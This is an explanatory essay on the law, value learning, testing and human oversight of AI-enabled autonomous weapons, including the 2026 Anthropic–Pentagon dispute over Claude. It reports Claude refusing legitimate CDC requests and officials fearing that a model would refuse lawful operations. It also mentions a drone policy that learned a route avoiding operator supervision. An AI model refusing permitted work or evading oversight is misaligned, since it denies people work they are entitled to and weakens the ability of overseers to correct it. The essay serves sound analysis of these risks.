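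Some legal scholars argue that the precaution rules require a particular analysis but don't require a human to perform it, and that machines may eventually do it better. The ICRC points out that the treaty addresses some of these duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". This wording is good evidence that a person must answer for the decision, but weaker evidence that a person must do all the analysis. The ICRC also accepts that machines can carry out technical tasks.

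### Reviewing a weapon that keeps learning

Article 36 requires a state that is studying, developing, acquiring or adopting a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers consider the weapon's normal or expected use, so they need to be able to predict what it will do.

The ICRC says that a state must review a weapon again if a modification changes how the weapon works or what effects it has. This includes changes that machine learning makes to how the weapon selects or engages targets. Suppose reviewers approve a drone-defence gun, and forty copies then keep learning in forty different towns. After a month the guns all differ from one another, and the approval may not describe any of them. Reviewers could examine each one, but the guns would keep changing unless somebody stopped the learning.

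Freezing the learned numbers solves this problem until engineers retrain the weapon. The radar-image tests suggest that retraining can change a weapon a great deal even if nobody intends it to, which is a good reason to treat retraining as a modification. Engineers retrained the X-62A's agents daily, and reviewers could hardly complete a full legal review every day.

The ICRC argues that a weapon whose learning changes its behaviour during an attack would probably be indiscriminate by nature, and so illegal in any setting. It is also doubtful about complex swarms whose behaviour people can predict only as probabilities. That objection seems too broad by itself, since gunners also know only the probable spread of their shells. But a learned classifier may fail on a kind of object that nobody thought to test, whereas shells land around a known aiming point.

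Schuller agrees that the law forbids a system if nobody can reasonably predict whether people could use it lawfully. He thinks this depends on what the weapon can physically do combined with what its program allows. He also warns that tight limits create a military disadvantage, because an enemy can more easily anticipate a weapon that behaves predictably.

### Whether existing law is enough

The ICRC thinks states need a new treaty banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people. Other autonomous weapons could strike only objects that are military by nature, in places without civilians, with limits on the duration, area and number of strikes. In August 2026, the UN expert group's draft text had no ban on targeting people and had dropped an earlier restriction to objects that are military by nature. The ICRC asked the group to include both, but endorsed the draft as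 a basis for negotiations.

Together, these two rules would limit autonomous weapons largely to targets that people can label reliably. A weapon that fires only at missiles doesn't have to recognise surrender or work out why somebody is stealing rifles. Some difficulties would remain, because a tank's crew can surrender, and Lundgren and Wood point out that debris from a weapon's targets can kill people on the ground.

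According to *Warfare* (2026), Israel, Russia, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States did not support a ban in advance. There is a serious case that existing law is enough, though a country can decline to support a ban without believing this. The existing rules apply to every weapon, whatever its technology, and the ICRC agrees. The ICRC also concedes that a rigorous Article 36 review should already lead to many of the limits it proposes. *Warfare* adds that it is difficult to regulate a technology that may look very different in five years.

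The ICRC replies that states disagree about what the existing rules require, so a treaty would clarify the limits. It cites blinding laser weapons, which states banned before anyone had used them in battle. Schuller prefers to judge weapons case by case, and expects some advanced AI weapons to be lawful and others not.

These positions lead to nearly the same result for a gun that shoots down missiles over the open sea, because such a gun could pass a careful review and satisfy most of the ICRC's limits. They differ most over weapons that target people. The ICRC would ban these outright, while a case-by-case review could approve one if the reviewers were satisfied that it would recognise a form of surrender that did not appear in its training.

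## Learning values from human judgments, and testing whether they were learned

A program can learn to forecast how many people a strike will kill, but somebody still has to judge whether that number is excessive. Designers can turn such judgments into reward weights by hand. They can also use *preference learning*, in which people say which of two actions is better and a program finds scores that fit their answers. Chatbot developers rely heavily on this method, and it could also produce a reward function for a weapon.

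### From comparisons to scores

Suppose officers watch pairs of recordings from a simulator. In one recording, the gun defending a town fires at a drone over a street, and in the other it holds fire. The officers pick the better recording each time. The program gives each action a score, s, and the Bradley–Terry formula, which two statisticians published in 1952, converts the difference between the scores into a predicted share of answers:

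P(officer prefers holding fire) = 1 / (1 + e^(s_fire − s_hold))

If two options have equal scores, the formula predicts that officers will split evenly between them. If holding fire scores 1 point more, it predicts that 73% of officers will prefer it, and a lead of 2 points raises that to 88%. Training works backward from the officers' preferences to the scores. If 73% prefer holding fire, the fitted difference in scores is ln(0.73 / 0.27), or about 1 point.

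In practice, a network calculates the scores from a description of the situation and the action, so it can also score situations that nobody compared. The scores then serve as rewards in ordinary reinforcement learning, replacing weights that designers set by hand.

The predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing. The scores therefore rank actions without showing whether any is acceptable. If officers compare two ways of bombing a hospital, they will prefer the one that kills fewer patients, and the program will score it higher. To learn that both are wrong, the program needs comparisons with not bombing the hospital. A separate ban on bombing hospitals would be even safer.

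The scores also measure how widely people agree, not how much is at stake. Perhaps 99% of officers prefer a cheap shell to an expensive one when both would stop the drone and hurt nobody, and 99% also prefer a shot that misses an ambulance to one that hits it. The formula gives a difference of about 4.6 in both cases, so a program that adds the scores would treat the money saved as making up for hitting the ambulance. Designers can catch this if they think to ask officers to compare a cheap shot that hits the ambulance with an expensive one that misses it.

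### What the 73% leaves out

The same 73% can come from different groups of officers. In one group, every officer is unsure and would choose to hold fire about 73 times out of 100. In another, 73 of every 100 officers would always hold fire and the other 27 would always shoot, because they disagree about how much risk to bystanders is acceptable. If each officer answers only once, the data look alike and the program learns the same difference of 1.

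The unsure officers might agree if a better camera showed whether the street was empty. The divided officers may all know that two people are in the street, in which case a better camera wouldn't help and someone with authority would have to decide which side's judgment the gun should follow.

Asking each officer the same question twice, far enough apart that they forget their first answer, would show whether the officers are individually unsure or divided among themselves. Unsure officers would repeat their answer about 61% of the time (0.73² + 0.27²), while divided officers would always repeat theirs. This requires recording who gave each answer.

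A policy trained to get the highest score would always hold fire in either case. The 27 officers who would shoot would not affect what it does in this situation, however good their reasons are.

### Whose judgments count

The choice of panel can change the scores as much as the choice of question. In a hypothetical case, 95% of military lawyers would hold fire, but only 51% of air-defence officers would.

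| Share of lawyers on the panel | Panel members who prefer holding fire | Difference in scores |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 62% | 0.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 1.0 |
| 75% | 84% | 1.7 |

Moving from the smallest share of lawyers to the largest more than triples the difference, although nobody has changed their mind.

Several groups have a claim to provide the judgments the weapon learns from. Commanders answer for the attack and know what it is meant to achieve, while lawyers know what the rules require. The public pays for the weapon, and a democratic army acts on the public's behalf. People in the town may be killed by a drone that gets through or by the wreckage of one that is shot down. They might accept more or less risk from wreckage than a lawyer would. Designers have the weakest claim, but they will make the choice by default if nobody else does.

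People in an enemy town also have a claim to a place on the panel, because the proportionality rule exists partly to protect them, but no army is likely to include them. That is one reason to keep legal limits separate from learned preferences. Another is that an attack can be unlawful even if 73% of a panel prefers it.

Machine ethics researchers have often turned to human experts for values, and a review by Vishwanath and colleagues lists 13 papers that did so. They observe that some of this work is closer to learning tastes than ethics, and give the example of a robot chef that learns to cook what its owner likes. The same mathematics applies to both, so developers of a weapon would have to make sure they ask the panel what is right or lawful, not which recording looks more impressive.

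### A car that learned from two people

A civilian experiment illustrates how hard it can be to tell what a program has learned from human preferences. In *The Ethical Decision Head*, Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated car to choose whether to stay on course, swerve left or swerve right when braking can't prevent a crash. They wrote 200 scenarios and kept 40 for testing. In their main test, they marked an answer correct if it caused the fewest pedestrian casualties.

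Two people from a general college population, neither of whom had studied ethical theory, compared pairs of outcomes and chose the more ethically appropriate one. A Bradley–Terry model turned their answers into a score. The car's reward weighted this score at 0.7 and basic safety at 0.3.

The car trained on human feedback gave the correct answer in 42.5% of the test scenarios, while accuracy without the feedback peaked at 90.3%. Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters preferred self-sacrifice to minimising casualties, and that the car learned this preference accurately.

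The results don't support that conclusion very well. Across all 200 scenarios, the car trained on human feedback never swerved left, although swerving left was correct in exactly half of them. A car that always swerved left would have scored 50%. Admiration for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why a car would avoid the left in particular. Mbrice and colleagues also report that the scoring model overfitted, meaning it learned noise in the raters' answers as if it were a pattern. Comparing a peak with a final test result may also exaggerate the gap.

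The study had only two raters, so it can't show what people in general value, as the researchers acknowledge. It is better evidence of the danger of monitoring only the learned score. During training, that score levelled off while the car's performance on the casualty rule kept getting worse. The researchers noticed because they had written the rule down beforehand and could compare the car's choices with it.

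Weapon developers could do the same. Lawyers could work out which option the law requires in a set of clear cases, and officers could give their preferences on the same cases without seeing the lawyers' answers. Where their answers differ, someone should find out why before a program learns from either.

### Judgments at a desk and choices under fire

An officer who compares recordings has time, quiet and nothing to fear, and might choose differently on a ship with a missile approaching. People are similarly inconsistent about cars. Mbrice and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which people favoured saving the most lives in the abstract but resisted the idea when they or their families would be the ones at risk.

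The calm judgment seems better to learn from, because fear is one of the reasons soldiers shoot civilians. It also suits fast weapons, because an officer can spend ten minutes on a case that the weapon will later have two seconds to decide.

Another problem with records of real combat is that they mix values with mistakes. If a soldier shot a farmer carrying a shovel, the record may not show whether he accepted the risk of killing a farmer or mistook the shovel for a rifle. A program trained to copy his choices would learn to shoot in both cases.

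But calm judgments can overlook the uncertainty in the weapon's information. If the officers read that a truck is carrying ammunition, most will say to fire. The weapon receives only a sensor reading, which may leave a 5% chance of civilians, as in the earlier example. To teach the weapon how to act on that reading, developers have to show the officers the reading, including its uncertainty. They should probably also include some officers who have been under fire, since people who have only worked at desks may underestimate the danger of waiting.

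### Matching an algorithm to a decision-maker

DARPA's In the Moment programme studies medical triage, not weapons. Experienced medics may treat the same casualties in a different order, so the programme describes a decision-maker by measurable attributes, such as risk aversion, and tries to match an algorithm to that profile.

Keeping separate profiles for the divided officers would avoid a compromise that nobody holds. If one group scores 0.9 for caution and the other 0.3, the average of 0.6 describes neither group. A commander could choose the cautious profile for a crowded town and the other for open water, and would be accountable for the choice.

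In the Moment also tests whether people are willing to delegate decisions to an algorithm. This matters because a commander who doesn't trust a weapon may leave it switched off when it is needed. However, willingness to delegate measures trust, and people can trust a person or algorithm that shares their blind spots. An officer who never thinks about falling wreckage might willingly delegate to an algorithm that also ignores it.

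### ASIMOV's attempt to measure ethics

Contractors on another DARPA programme, ASIMOV, are building benchmarks, which are standard tests that produce a score. The benchmarks are meant to measure how ethically difficult a military scenario is and how ready a particular system is to act in it. DARPA (2024) announced seven contracts in December 2024 and stressed that the programme is not building weapons, developing autonomous systems or designing algorithms for them.

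The values that count in ASIMOV are mostly the military's. DARPA's *ASIMOV* page defines "military operational values" as the principles, standards and qualities that guide military personnel during operations, and treats following the commander's intent as a key part of the work. A separate group advises on ethical, legal and social questions.

DARPA's *Autonomy Standards and Ideals with Military Operational Values (ASIMOV) Program* (2024), the call for proposals, describes how contractors should test systems against the Pentagon's five principles for AI, which require it to be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. They break each principle into behaviour that a test can measure, such as disengaging, predicting an unintended consequence or moving to another target. Each principle gets its own readiness level, so a system might reach level 5 for "responsible" and level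 8 for "equitable".

The contractors also build simulators that generate scenes as infrared, laser and radar sensors would record them. They can make a scenario harder one step at a time, for example by cutting communications, changing the rules of engagement, moving civilians closer or having the enemy fake a surrender.

A score based only on whether a system fired would not show why it held fire. It might hold fire near an ambulance only because its battery was low. DARPA therefore wants "test ports" that reveal intermediate steps, such as the system's estimate of collateral damage. It accepts that this may rule out testing systems whose internal workings cannot be inspected.

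The call set targets for the benchmarks themselves:

| Measure | What it counts | Phase 1 target | Phase 2 target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Cases the benchmark can score | 80% | 95% |
| Repeatability | Trials that return the correct level | 68% | 95% |

A third measure gives higher scores to benchmarks that need fewer inputs. In DARPA's example of repeatability, 30 of 50 slightly different versions of a scenario return the same score, so repeatability is 60%.

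That example rewards consistency, but a benchmark can be consistently wrong. Some small changes should also change the score. A child stepping into view may alter only a few pixels but makes the scenario much harder ethically. Somebody therefore has to decide in advance which changes matter, which is another value judgement. DARPA partly addresses this by having a government team check the results independently and the advisory group review them.

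DARPA wants to measure how a weapon reasons about an engagement separately from how well it recognises objects. This helps engineers find the cause of a failure. But a weapon could earn a high ethical score and still kill people because it misread a radar image, so testers would have to use the score alongside ordinary tests of recognition.

One of the seven contracts went to the University of New South Wales, which works with Arizona State University on "Adversarial Generative Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems". The project's leader, Deane-Peter Baker, told ASU News that earlier international debate had been general, while this project tries to evaluate particular systems (*ASU researchers awarded DARPA contract to develop framework for measuring ethical readiness*). Another contractor, Lockheed Martin, also develops AI for combat aircraft. That work gives it useful knowledge, but also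 an obvious conflict of interest, because it may later have to pass a test it helped write.

The call was for two 12-month phases, the second optional, so work that began around the announcement would finish at about the end of 2026. The targets were ambitions. "We don't know if what we're trying to do is even possible," the programme's manager, T. J. Klausutis, said in DARPA's announcement.

### What 3,000 clean runs would prove

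Even a perfect benchmark can only sample a weapon's behaviour. Suppose a gun goes through 3,000 independent test runs without once firing when it shouldn't. If its true failure rate were 0.1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be

0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

At 95% confidence, the tests can't rule out a failure rate of about 0.1%. When no run fails, the highest failure rate that tests can't rule out is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A gun with a 0.1% failure rate would fail about ten times in a war where it faced 10,000 engagements. To lower the limit to one in a million, engineers would need about 3 million runs without a failure, which only a simulator could supply.

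The runs also have to be independent. If engineers make 3,000 runs by changing the lighting a hundred times in each of 30 scenes, and the gun behaves the same way in a scene whatever the lighting, they have tested only 30 cases. Even if the gun makes no errors, its failure rate could still be as high as 9.5%.

If a run fails and engineers retrain the gun, the count of clean runs should start again.

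The 0.1% also applies only to situations like those in the tests. It may not hold if conditions change (distribution shift) or if an enemy seeks out situations that exploit the gun's weaknesses. Engineers can search for weaknesses too, by changing a scenario until the gun fails. This finds more problems per run than random testing, but it can't be used to estimate a failure rate because the cases are no longer a representative sample.

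More test runs do not help with a value that the testers overlooked, because each run is judged against someone's definition of failure. If that definition covers harm to people and buildings but not to power lines, a run in which the gun cuts off a hospital's electricity counts as a pass. When the same people choose the training labels and the test criteria, both are likely to have the same omission.

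### Values that come with a general model

A general-purpose language model, which can plan, write and operate software, has some values built in before a weapon's developers start work, because the company that made it trained it to help with some requests and refuse others. An armed force is unlikely to use such a model to aim a last-ditch gun, but might use one to plan strikes or propose targets.

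Anthropic's model Claude, which US defence agencies have used since 2024, is the best-documented case. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes three protections in the commercial version. Anthropic trains the model to follow human values and intentions, runs safeguards that can detect and sometimes block harmful use, and requires customers to agree to a usage policy. In the government version, the safeguard only records risk scores, which Anthropic can't see, and it can't block anything.

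A model keeps its trained tendency to refuse wherever it is deployed, whereas a usage policy is only a contract. According to the court, Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing its usage policy for military customers. If the military broke that contract, the model would behave exactly as before. A contractual ban on autonomous weapons therefore does not teach the model which targets are bad.

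A model trained to refuse some requests can also refuse legitimate ones. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The court found that Anthropic had worked promptly with the government to fix this. A refusal may delay a disease researcher by an afternoon, but in missile defence it could lead to the loss of a ship. A model that refuses too little could cause civilian deaths, so an armed force would have to test for both errors.

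### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute over Claude was about Anthropic's contract with the Department of Defense, which now also calls itself the Department of War. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

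Anthropic's objection to autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026), the company's chief executive, argued that today's leading AI systems are not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons, and that without proper oversight these weapons can't exercise the judgment of trained troops. He accepted that they "may prove critical for our national defense", and said the company had offered to work with the department on reliability but the department had not accepted. He acknowledged that military decisions belong to the department, and promised to help it move to another supplier if it preferred one.

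The department argued that a supplier shouldn't decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over operational decisions. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, told the district court that Anthropic's leaders had said in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception. If that is accurate, it is a serious objection for fast weapons, because nobody can call a company during a time-critical engagement. AFPI, a think tank that supported the government in court, quotes its lawyer Joel Thayer arguing that people accountable to the public, not profit-seeking companies, should set the terms of war.

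The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operational decisions beyond its usage terms, and found that Anthropic can't access, alter or shut down a model once the military has deployed it. These findings weaken the claim about a veto during operations, but a contract that forbids a lawful use still limits what the military can plan. Accepting "all lawful uses" would not have removed every limit, since the department's directive requires senior review of most autonomous weapons. But the department can rewrite that directive, so a worried supplier has a reason to want its own terms.

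On 27 February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. He formally did so on 3 March under two laws. Anthropic challenged both designations, and the courts disagreed.

In August, the district court in California struck down one of them. It held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, but added that the department is free to choose its AI suppliers. On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority found it reasonable to fear that lives could be lost if the model refused to cooperate during an operation, and held that this law applies even if the developer has no bad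 intent.

The majority relied partly on Anthropic's past refusals and on evidence that it had said a potential operation would break its terms. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) objects that Anthropic had already resolved the refusals. The California court added that the record doesn't show what an Anthropic executive had questioned about one operation, and that Amodei had told the department the company had no objection.

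Both sides were worried that Claude was unpredictable. Anthropic feared that it might attack the wrong people, and the government feared that it might refuse a lawful order. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, one appeals judge worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and another called it a "black box". Unpredictability supports the government's caution about depending on Claude, but it also supports Anthropic's view that nobody should put Claude in charge of a weapon yet. The courts were deciding whether the designations were lawful, which doesn't settle how reliable the model is.

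Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). Seventeen former national security officials backed the request, arguing that the ruling would discourage developers from setting safeguards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed it on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. Unless the court rehears the case, the designation under the second law stands.

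On 20 November, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). He said Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those restrictions are much broader than the two exceptions in Amodei's February statement, and Amodei had listed operational planning among the military's existing uses of Claude. Michael may have had the stricter commercial terms in mind.

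## Human oversight when decisions take seconds

If 50 drones reach a town within 60 seconds and one operator has to judge them all, the operator has an average of 1.2 seconds for each. In that time the operator must notice the new track, look at it, decide and press a button. Drones rarely arrive at even intervals, so some will leave less time.

If a proper look takes six seconds, the operator can judge only 10 of the 50 drones. Five operators could look at all 50, but they would have to divide the sky without leaving gaps, and the town would need five trained people on duty whenever an attack might come.

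Software can save time by sorting the tracks. If it marks 45 as clear and 5 as doubtful, an operator who checks only the doubtful ones has 12 seconds for each. But the operator can catch the software's mistakes only if they are among those five. In radar-image tests by Rainey and colleagues, one network misclassified about 220 images that its detector hadn't flagged as unfamiliar, so an operator who checked only flagged images would have missed all of those errors.

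A fighter pilot who supervises drones also has an aircraft to fly. *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement* cites an analyst who doubts that pilots in combat have time to manage drones as well. The paper gives a hypothetical example in which a drone rapidly presents its pilot with a list of targets, including a civilian aircraft that it has wrongly tagged as a threat. The pilot may miss the error in the rush.

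### Approval, veto and limits set beforehand

An operator can approve each engagement, veto engagements the weapon is about to carry out, or set limits beforehand and let the weapon work within them. When there are more targets than the operator can judge, approval and veto differ mainly in whether the weapon attacks if the operator doesn't respond.

Suppose 48 of the 50 drones belong to the enemy and 2 are friendly. The gun is fast enough to shoot at all of them. The operator examines 10, picked at random, and judges every one correctly. On average, this is the result:

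| | Gun waits for approval | Gun fires unless vetoed |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy drones it fires at | 9.6 | 48 |
| Enemy drones it lets through | 38.4 | 0 |
| Friendly drones it fires at | 0 | 1.6 |

The operator does the same work in both columns. A commander defending a town would probably prefer the veto and accept losing a friendly drone or two. But the gun would then fire at about 40 targets that nobody had judged.

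Approval adds human judgment about a particular target only if the operator has information that the weapon lacks. An operator with a separate camera can see that what the weapon classified as a drone is a paraglider. If the screen shows only a red triangle, approving the strike repeats the weapon's classification.

A veto can express the same judgment, but the absence of one is only weak evidence that the operator approved. An operator who vetoes nothing may have found every shot acceptable or may have been looking at another part of the screen, and the weapon's log would be the same in either case.

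Setting limits beforehand requires a commander to judge places and kinds of object rather than individual targets. A commander might let the gun fire for the next 20 minutes, only over the fields east of the town, and only at objects flying below 500 metres and faster than 15 metres a second. To choose those limits well, the commander has to know who is in the fields, how long they will stay there and what else flies that way. The commander may have an hour to think and a lawyer to ask. But an air ambulance flying low over the fields at 40 metres a second would still meet every condition. In the terms of The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine*, the human is *out of the loop* if nobody supervises the gun after the limits are set.

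The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill Senator Adam Schiff introduced in June, would make such limits compulsory for American autonomous weapons that use AI. Each weapon would have to complete its engagements within a set time, area and list of targets, or stop. It could not widen those limits without explicit human authorisation. The Pentagon would also have to name an accountable commander for each engagement "or class of engagements", which leaves room for weapons too fast for anyone to approve every shot.

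The bill is stricter about uncrewed platforms that lose contact with their operators. Such platforms could attack only targets that an operator had already selected. This would protect people from a drone that goes looking for targets after losing its link. But an enemy could also jam the radios of a swarm of interceptor drones to stop them from choosing new targets. Jamming would not restrict a gun on a crewed ship in this way.

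### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, even when other evidence contradicts it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* describes two experiments on this bias. Participants in a simulation first identified each target as an enemy or a civilian ally. A robot then gave its opinion, and participants could keep or reverse their answer. The robot's opinions were random, but they still made participants about 20% less accurate in both experiments.

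Participants were less willing to change their minds about a civilian ally than about an enemy. The researchers suggest that people may therefore be better at resisting bad advice to shoot than bad advice to hold fire. This could protect bystanders but endanger a unit under attack. At Tower 22, defenders may have held fire because they mistook an enemy drone for an American one.

A real classifier is usually right, so trusting it usually helps, and an error rate alone doesn't show how much of that trust is misplaced. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2024) uses a stricter measure. Participants assessed tissue slides alone, then with an AI's suggestion. A case counted as automation bias only if the participant changed a correct answer to a wrong one after seeing an incorrect suggestion. An air-defence unit could run the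 same test with recorded radar tracks, including some that the testers had deliberately mislabelled.

The effect on a weapon could be large. In the earlier example of 1,000 tracks, the classifier flagged about 10 hostile tracks and 10 harmless ones. An operator who independently recognises 80% of harmless tracks would stop 8 of the 10 wrong shots. If the same operator accepted the classifier's label unchecked half the time, they would stop only 4.

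The evidence is mixed on whether people defer more to automation when they are hurried. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which time pressure increased reliance on automation and another in which it reduced it. This may not matter much when an operator has 1.2 seconds for each target, because even a sceptical operator can't correct a label they have no time to check.

Military officers may be especially prone to automation bias, according to *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), partly because the average officer may lack the technical training to understand AI's risks. The paper also cites an argument that if an army's procedures require operators to accept the machine's recommendations without question, the fault lies with the procedures rather than the operator.

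### The Patriot losses of 2003

The best-known case of operators trusting an air-defence system too much happened before machine learning was common in weapons. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American system that defends against missiles and aircraft, shot down two friendly aircraft. It destroyed a British Tornado near the Kuwaiti border on 23 March, killing both crew, and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing the pilot.

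In 2004, the Ministry of Defence published the findings of a British board of inquiry into the loss of the Tornado. Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The criteria for that classification were very broad because they covered such missiles worldwide rather than the ones Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's radio identification wasn't working, and the Patriot battery was missing communications equipment that would have given its crew a fuller picture of the sky. The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than false alarms, and they fired in what they believed was self-defence.

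The firing crew had a minute to decide, 50 times as long as 1.2 seconds, and still shot down the Tornado. They could approve or refuse the shot, but almost everything they knew about the target came from the system that had misclassified it.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had run largely automatically and that its operators had learned to trust the software. That approach would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq allied flights outnumbered enemy missiles by thousands to one, so even a very low rate of false alarms was dangerous.

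These losses are evidence about human approval, which a learned system would need just as much. They aren't evidence about learned policies, because Patriot followed rules that people had written. The underlying fault might be harder to find in a learned system. Investigators could read Patriot's criteria and see that they were too broad, but a network's criteria are spread across its internal numbers.

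### What the weapon must get right without help

The less an operator can stop, the fewer mistakes the weapon can be allowed to make. Suppose a town will accept one wrong shot per 1,000 engagements. These invented figures show how the time for a veto affects what the designers have to achieve:

| Time for a veto | Wrong shots the operator stops | Wrong shots the weapon may attempt, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
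| 10 seconds | 90% | 10 |
| 3 seconds | 50% | 2 |
| 1 second | None | 1 |

Cutting the time from ten seconds to one means the weapon has to be ten times as reliable before it reaches the town. The designers have to achieve this through the reward function, the training data and built-in limits.

The problem is worse for harms that the designers forgot to include in the reward function. If the function ignores falling wreckage, the gun won't have learned to avoid dropping it on children in a playground. An operator with ten seconds might notice the children and stop the gun, but one second is too short for that.

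The training objective also affects how much time the operator gets. Say the gun detects a drone 20 seconds before the last moment it can safely fire. If each second of delay lowers the reward by 0.1 and waiting brings no benefit, training favours firing at once, which leaves no time for a veto. If the designers instead reward the gun for showing its intended target early and waiting, the operator could have most of the 20 seconds. But a gun that waits may not have time for a second shot if the first misses. As in the off-switch game, the delay is worthwhile only if the operator is likely to know something useful.

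Designers could also deduct points for each vetoed shot so that the gun proposes fewer bad ones. They would have to do this carefully, because the same deduction can teach a policy to avoid supervision, as it did with the drone that learned to take the valley route.

### Learning from engagements afterwards

A weapon whose model is frozen can't learn during a fight, but its developers can use records of past engagements to improve the next version. An operator who had 1.2 seconds during the attack can review the recording for an hour afterward. Developers can expand the training data with scenes in which the weapon failed, correct the labels or raise a penalty that proved too low.

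This works only if somebody records the harm. In the earlier example, firing at once carried a 0.02 chance of harming a civilian, so a cap of 0.01 ruled it out. Suppose investigators hear about only a quarter of the injuries, because the others happen in districts they don't visit. Developers who relied on their records would estimate the chance at 0.005 and let the next version fire at once, making the weapon more dangerous even though the review was honest.

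Weapons record what their own sensors detect, such as the track, the score and whether the target disappeared, but somebody on the ground has to find out where the wreckage fell and who was there. The records clause in Schiff's bill covers targeting data, the system's decision logic and the operators' actions, and requires enough detail for a later review. It doesn't specifically mention civilian injuries. Records of vetoes are also useful, especially if operators note why they stopped a shot.

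The American Tomahawk missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026 illustrates what can go wrong when an observation doesn't reach the people who need it. The target was a fixed site, and the decision to strike wasn't made by a fast autonomous weapon. Reports of the death toll range from about 120 children to at least 168, an Iranian state media figure cited in *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* (Lyngaas, 2026). *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (The New Indian Express) reports that an intelligence analyst had noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database. The database still listed the school as a military facility.

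AI's role in the strike is only partly established. The US military was using Maven Smart System, Palantir software that gathers intelligence and helps staff prepare targets. According to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, unnamed officials told Bloomberg that some personnel had relied on the software too heavily and expected it to catch outdated information. Palantir replied that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The Pentagon hasn't published its investigation, and the available reporting doesn't show that an AI system decided to attack the school. After the strike, which killed children, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies in the intelligence behind a target, the kind of correction a review can produce.

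### The April 2026 doctrine and the Pentagon's statement

The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 without announcing the change. According to a Bloomberg report republished by NDTV, a new chapter on the future describes a move from weapons and software that rely on a human to initiate actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

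A Pentagon official said that a human is always in the loop for "critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI technologies "do not autonomously select or strike targets". Defense Secretary Hegseth had earlier told senators that AI wasn't making lethal decisions, Lyngaas reports.

The doctrine and the statement don't necessarily contradict each other, because one describes a possible future and the other current practice. The statement also refers only to AI, and the official may not count older weapons with hand-written rules. It is less clear which decisions the official considers "critical". If 50 drones are approaching a base, the decision to switch the gun to automatic is surely critical, but the official's wording doesn't make clear whether the decision to fire each shot is too.

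A person can make every final decision without exercising much judgment. The Patriot crew, for example, made the final decision about the Tornado. The doctrine warns against relying too much on AI output without oversight. It calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but doesn't provide them. It also leaves commanders responsible for the effects of an attack, whatever automated tools they use.

### The September hearing in Washington

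Witnesses told members of Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The automation-bias experiments and the Patriot losses support that warning.

The notice for the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's hearing *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* lists five witnesses, from Amnesty International USA, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a governance institute and a university ethics centre. None represented the Pentagon or a weapons company, so no witness had the job of explaining how slower decisions might endanger a unit under attack.

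The hearing record includes the New York Times report on the Russian drone strike in Zaporizhzhia. Its headline describes the drone as guided "entirely" by AI, although operators apparently sent it to the petrol station. Those operators chose an area but probably never judged the propane tanks or the people beside them.

### The Geneva decision

The main international forum for rules on autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose protocols already cover mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Before the treaty's review conference in November 2026, a group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it would be binding (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?*, 2026).

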